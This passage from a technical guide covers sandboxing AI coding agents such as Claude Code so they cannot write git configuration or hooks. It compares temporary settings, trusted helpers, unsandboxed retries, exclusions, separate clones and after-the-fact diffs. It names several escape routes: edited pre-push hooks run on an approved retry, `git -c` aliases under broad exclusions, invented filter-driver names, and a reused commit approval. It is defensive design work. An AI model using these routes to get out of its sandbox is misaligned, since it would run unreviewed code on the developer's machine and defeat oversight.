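export GIT_CONFIG_KEY_1=checkout.guess        GIT_CONFIG_VALUE_1=false
export GIT_CONFIG_KEY_2=push.default          GIT_CONFIG_VALUE_2=current
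export GIT_CONFIG_KEY_3=push.autoSetupRemote  GIT_CONFIG_VALUE_3=false
```

With these four settings:

- `git switch -c fix origin/main` no longer tries to record an upstream branch, so it finishes.
- `git switch parser-fix` fails before it changes anything if the branch exists only on the server. According to Git's manual for `git switch`, `checkout.guess` controls whether git creates the local branch by itself. With it off, the dangerous half-finished switch becomes an ordinary error.
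- A bare `git push` sends the current branch to a branch of the same name and doesn't ask for an upstream branch.
- The last setting matters only if the developer has turned on `push.autoSetupRemote`, which would make the bare push try to write.

An agent can undo these settings at any time with `-c`, so they are only a convenience. The lock still provides the protection.

In Git 2.54 or later, the variables can also define a hook. Setting `hook.checks.event` to `pre-commit` and `hook.checks.command` to `pre-commit run` should make git run the project's checks at each commit, even though the lock prevents installing the script in `.git/hooks`.

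Programs that start git can set these variables too. Google's Fuchsia operating system project has a function that turns a table of settings into GIT_CONFIG_COUNT and the matching key and value variables. An earlier internal variable packed each name and value into one string, which callers had to escape. According to the commit message for the new variables, escaping was hard to do safely when the values came from somebody else.

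### Tools that clear git's variables

*Redirect git to a curated gitconfig rather than masking the host’s* (2026) is a design note from a project that runs Claude Code in a bubblewrap sandbox. The project used an environment variable to point git to a prepared settings file with its own credential helpers and URL rewrites. Some tools remove git's environment variables before they start git, and the project also mounted /dev/null over the machine's own settings files as a second precaution.

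This broke pre-commit, among other tools. Pre-commit cleared the variable, so its git processes read the empty files instead of the prepared one. In May 2026, the project decided the mounts had added no protection and removed them, but kept the redirect through GIT_CONFIG_GLOBAL and GIT_CONFIG_SYSTEM. Tools that clear these variables now read the machine-wide file, which the project accepts.

GIT_CONFIG_COUNT may survive where those two variables don't. Pre-commit has a function that clears Git's environment variables, and the version in Debian's *git.py* keeps the count and its key-value pairs. An older Debian copy has no exception for the pairs, so whether the settings survive depends on the installed version. The function exists because Git sets variables such as GIT_DIR while it runs a hook, and these can make a `git clone` inside the hook clone the wrong repository.

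Running `git config get --show-scope push.default` from inside a tool shows whether the settings arrive. If they do, the output begins with `command`.

Preparation, replacement commands and temporary settings can together handle all eight failures in the example session under the two-path lock. This requires that the agent follow its instructions and that the developer have anticipated the submodule and the extra remote.

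### Let something outside the sandbox make the write

Sometimes the line really has to go into .git/config, for instance because the developer wants to continue on the agent's branch with the usual short commands. A trusted program outside the sandbox can then write it for the agent. This script records an upstream branch and does nothing else:

```
#!/bin/sh
# usage: set-upstream BRANCH
git check-ref-format --branch "$1" >/dev/null || exit 1
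git show-ref --verify --quiet "refs/remotes/origin/$1" || exit 1
exec git branch --set-upstream-to="origin/$1" "$1"
```

The agent chooses only the branch name. The script checks that the name is valid and that `origin` has a branch with that name, so the agent can't use the script to set any other key or to make `fix` follow `main`. The script must be stored where the agent can't edit it. In Claude Code, a local MCP server (a program that offers the agent extra tools) runs outside the sandbox and could provide this script as a tool.

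The alternative is to run the failed command again without the sandbox. Claude Code can do this with a parameter called `dangerouslyDisableSandbox`. According to Anthropic, the permission mode determines who approves the second attempt:

| Permission mode | Who approves an unsandboxed retry |
|---|---|
| Manual, acceptEdits | the developer, at a prompt marked "unsandboxed" |
| auto | a separate classifier model |
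| bypassPermissions | nobody; the command runs |
| dontAsk | nobody; Claude Code refuses |

But a developer who is tired of prompts may already have added an allow rule such as `Bash(git push *)`. The rule was probably meant for commands inside the sandbox, but it also approves the retry, so the command runs with full access and no prompt. An ask rule for `Bash(dangerouslyDisableSandbox:true)` takes precedence over the allow rule and brings the prompt back.

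Retrying `git push -u` outside the sandbox does more than write the upstream lines. Git also runs the pre-push hook again, and in a husky project that hook is a tracked script that the agent can edit. By approving the push, the developer may also run code that the agent just wrote. `git branch --set-upstream-to=origin/fix fix` writes the same two lines without running that hook, so it's the better command to approve.

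The agent may also never ask for a retry, since `git push -u` exits with status 0 under a two-path lock.

### What an approval should check

Approving "a change to a remote" or "a git config command" is too broad, because several settings in a remote's section specify programs. `remote.NAME.uploadpack` and `remote.NAME.receivepack` specify the program that git runs on the remote side for a fetch or a push. If the remote's address is a local directory, that program runs on the developer's own machine. `remote.NAME.vcs` selects a helper program that git uses to talk to the remote.

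A harmless key can have a harmful value too. `branch.feature-x.merge` names no program, but the value `refs/heads/main` sent a feature branch to main in the GitKraken case. A careful helper or reviewer therefore looks at both:

| Key | Value to accept | Problem with other values |
|---|---|---|
| `branch.NAME.remote` | the name of an existing remote | pushes and pulls can go to an unknown address |
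| `branch.NAME.merge` | the branch with the same name | a push can update the wrong branch |
| `remote.NAME.url`, `.pushurl` | an address on a server the team uses | pushes can send the code to a stranger |
| `remote.NAME.fetch` | a rule that stores branches under refs/remotes/NAME | a fetch can overwrite local branches |
| `remote.NAME.uploadpack`, `.receivepack`, `.vcs` | none, unless the developer's own tools set it | git runs the named program |
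| `submodule.NAME.update` | `checkout`, `merge`, `rebase` or `none` | a value that starts with `!` is a shell command |
| `core.hooksPath` | the project's usual hooks directory | git runs hooks from another place |

Addresses need the same care as program names, because an address that uses Git's `ext` protocol contains a command to run. Git blocks this protocol by default, but changing `protocol.ext.allow` would permit it.

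An approval should also apply only to the operation the reviewer saw. In an early version of Commey's prototype, the agent could get approval for a commit, stage another file and then use the approval, so the commit contained a file nobody had reviewed. The finished version ties a commit's approval to the exact command and the staged content. The approval works once and expires after ten minutes.

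### What a command exclusion exposes

An exclusion makes every command that matches a pattern run outside the sandbox. This avoids the failed first attempt. On macOS, Anthropic suggests it for pushes and fetches over SSH, which don't work inside Claude Code's sandbox. But excluded commands can connect to any server and write anywhere the developer can.

A pattern as broad as `git *` cancels the lock because it covers `git config set`. It also covers `git -c`, which can define an alias that runs any shell command, so an agent can run any command outside the sandbox as long as the line starts with `git`. Even the narrower `git push *` runs the pre-push hook and allows the `--receive-pack` option, which names a program.

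A narrower entry in Claude Code's settings should be enough for upstream branches:

```json
{
  "sandbox": {
    "excludedCommands": ["git branch --set-upstream-to=*"]
  }
}
```

The agent then pushes with `git push origin fix` and records the upstream branch in a second command. Excluded commands still go through Claude Code's permission rules. If the agent joins several commands, each must match an exclusion entry, and a `cd` or a redirect to a file keeps the whole line in the sandbox. These restrictions are sensible, but they can confuse developers when an exclusion works for one form of a command and not another.

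The command-line version of Devin, another coding agent, has similar exclusions. Its documentation gives the example of git commands that need blocked hooks or credentials. Each rule can allow a command to run outside the sandbox, require approval first, or deny it. The most specific rule applies, so a rule for `git push *` overrides one for `git *`. Commands that Devin can't parse stay in the sandbox. If a team's rules and a user's rules conflict, the stricter result applies.

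### Give the agent its own clone

In a separate clone, the agent can write the configuration and install hooks freely, because the developer's repository has its own copies of both files. Without any special product, the setup looks like this:

```
git clone --no-local /home/dev/project /home/dev/agent-copy
git -C /home/dev/agent-copy remote set-url origin \
    https://example.com/team/project.git
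# run the agent with write access only to /home/dev/agent-copy, then:
cd /home/dev/project
git fetch /home/dev/agent-copy fix
git diff HEAD...FETCH_HEAD
git switch -c fix FETCH_HEAD
```

The second command is necessary because a new clone's origin is the repository it was cloned from. The fetch copies commits but no settings and nothing from .git/hooks. Starting the new branch from FETCH_HEAD also keeps git from recording the agent's copy as the branch's upstream. The developer should review the commits in the original directory, since git commands run in agent-copy use the agent's settings.

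Docker's clone mode, which a developer starts with `sbx run --clone claude .`, automates much of this. The clone receives the developer's remotes, except those that are paths on the host. According to Docker, the developer's repository gets a remote called `sandbox-NAME`, so that this is enough to see the agent's work:

```
git fetch sandbox-NAME
git diff main..sandbox-NAME/fix
```

Adding that remote writes to the developer's .git/config. Docker's program adds the remote from outside the sandbox and refreshes it each time the sandbox starts, so an immutable flag on the host's file would block these writes. The remote also relies on `uploadpack`, one of the settings that name a program, so a helper that always rejected this key would reject Docker's legitimate use of it.

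Some git programs ignore `uploadpack`. For those, Docker offers an older connection method that opens a local network port without a password, so other accounts on the same computer can read the repository and its history.

In clone mode, the developer can't see the agent's edits live, because only committed work reaches the developer's repository. The developer can fetch commits only while the sandbox is running, and `sbx rm` deletes the clone along with any commits that nobody fetched or pushed. The developer must choose clone mode when creating the sandbox and can't switch an existing one. The clone also lacks untracked files, which often include installed packages and local settings that the project needs to run.

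Docker advises giving each task its own worktree or clone inside the sandbox when several run at once, because branches in one directory share the same files. It also offers a sandbox that isn't connected to a host directory, where the agent clones from the server and pushes its branches back for the developer to review as pull requests.

A clone doesn't make the agent's code safe. A changed .husky/pre-commit arrives with the commits and can run after the developer switches to the branch, so the developer has to review the commits before switching.

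### Leave the files writable and compare them afterwards

The alternative to all five approaches is to have no lock. The harness (the program that runs the agent) overrides dangerous settings whenever it calls git, and someone compares the files after the session. A harness that wants to show the agent's changes could run:

```
git --no-pager -c core.hooksPath=/dev/null -c core.fsmonitor=false \
    diff --no-ext-diff --no-textconv
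```

This ignores the repository's hooks directory and `core.fsmonitor`, which can name a program that reports changed files. It also turns off external programs for viewing output, comparing files and converting them to text.

The command can still run a program that the agent chose, such as a filter driver, which converts files as git reads or writes them. The repository's config defines the program under `filter.NAME.clean`, where NAME can be anything, and .gitattributes assigns the driver to files. The harness can't override a setting without knowing its name, and the agent can invent a new name at any time. The same is true of merge drivers, `remote.NAME.uploadpack` and `hook.NAME.command`.

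Git now offers a partial solution for hooks. The manual for version 2.56.1 describes `hook.EVENT.enabled`, which can switch off all hooks for an event, whatever their names. Event names are fixed, so a harness can set `hook.pre-commit.enabled` to false and do the same for every other event. Git has no similar general switch for filters.

A harness could list the settings first and override every filter it finds, but the agent may add another before git runs. Overrides can also cause errors. When Commey set `diff.external` to an empty value to disable it, git tried to run an empty command every time it compared text. The prototype now uses `--no-ext-diff` and pins 14 other settings. For filters, it relies on the operating system to stop git from starting unapproved programs. Running the harness's own git commands inside the sandbox is therefore a better defence than a longer list of overrides.

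In October 2026, Commey reported that this prototype, which lets only git write to .git, completed 43 of 46 single operations and 4 of 7 longer workflows. The failures came mainly from its limits on new processes, virtual environments and `git commit -a`.

The comparison after the session needs a copy that the agent can't write:

```
mkdir -p ~/git-before
cp -Rp .git/config .git/hooks ~/git-before/
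# run the agent's session, then:
diff -u ~/git-before/config .git/config
diff -r ~/git-before/hooks .git/hooks
ls -l .git/hooks
```

The last command is needed because `diff` doesn't report when an existing file has been made executable. It's better not to use `git config list` for the comparison, because on a terminal git normally shows that list through a pager, and the changed configuration can set which program that is.

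After ordinary work, the difference should be new upstream branches and perhaps a remote. A script can accept those lines using the rules in the approval table and show the developer anything else. Worktrees, submodules and included files need the same comparison.

This finds a bad change only after the agent has made it, and by then the editor or a shell prompt may already have triggered it. Someone also has to make the comparison every time, before the first git command.

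### The approaches compared

The first three rows can be combined freely, and they need no approval during the session.

| Approach | Example | What it restores | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write before the session | `git submodule update --init`, then start the sandbox | everything the developer foresaw | needs that come up later |
| Use commands that need no write | `git push origin fix` | branches, pushes, fetches, manual checks | upstream branches and automatic hooks; the agent must know the forms |
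| Supply temporary settings | `git -c`, GIT_CONFIG_COUNT | most settings, for a command or a session | permanence; some tools clear the variables |
| Trusted helper | a script that only sets upstream branches | the chosen writes, permanently | time to write it and check its inputs |
| Approved retry or exclusion | an unsandboxed `git branch --set-upstream-to` | any command that someone approves | the sandbox, for that command and what it starts |
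| Separate clone | `sbx run --clone claude .` | all git commands for the agent | a live view of edits; the developer has to fetch the work |
| No lock, with overrides and comparison | `diff -u ~/git-before/config .git/config` | all git commands, in the developer's own directory | prevention; overrides miss settings with names the repository chooses |
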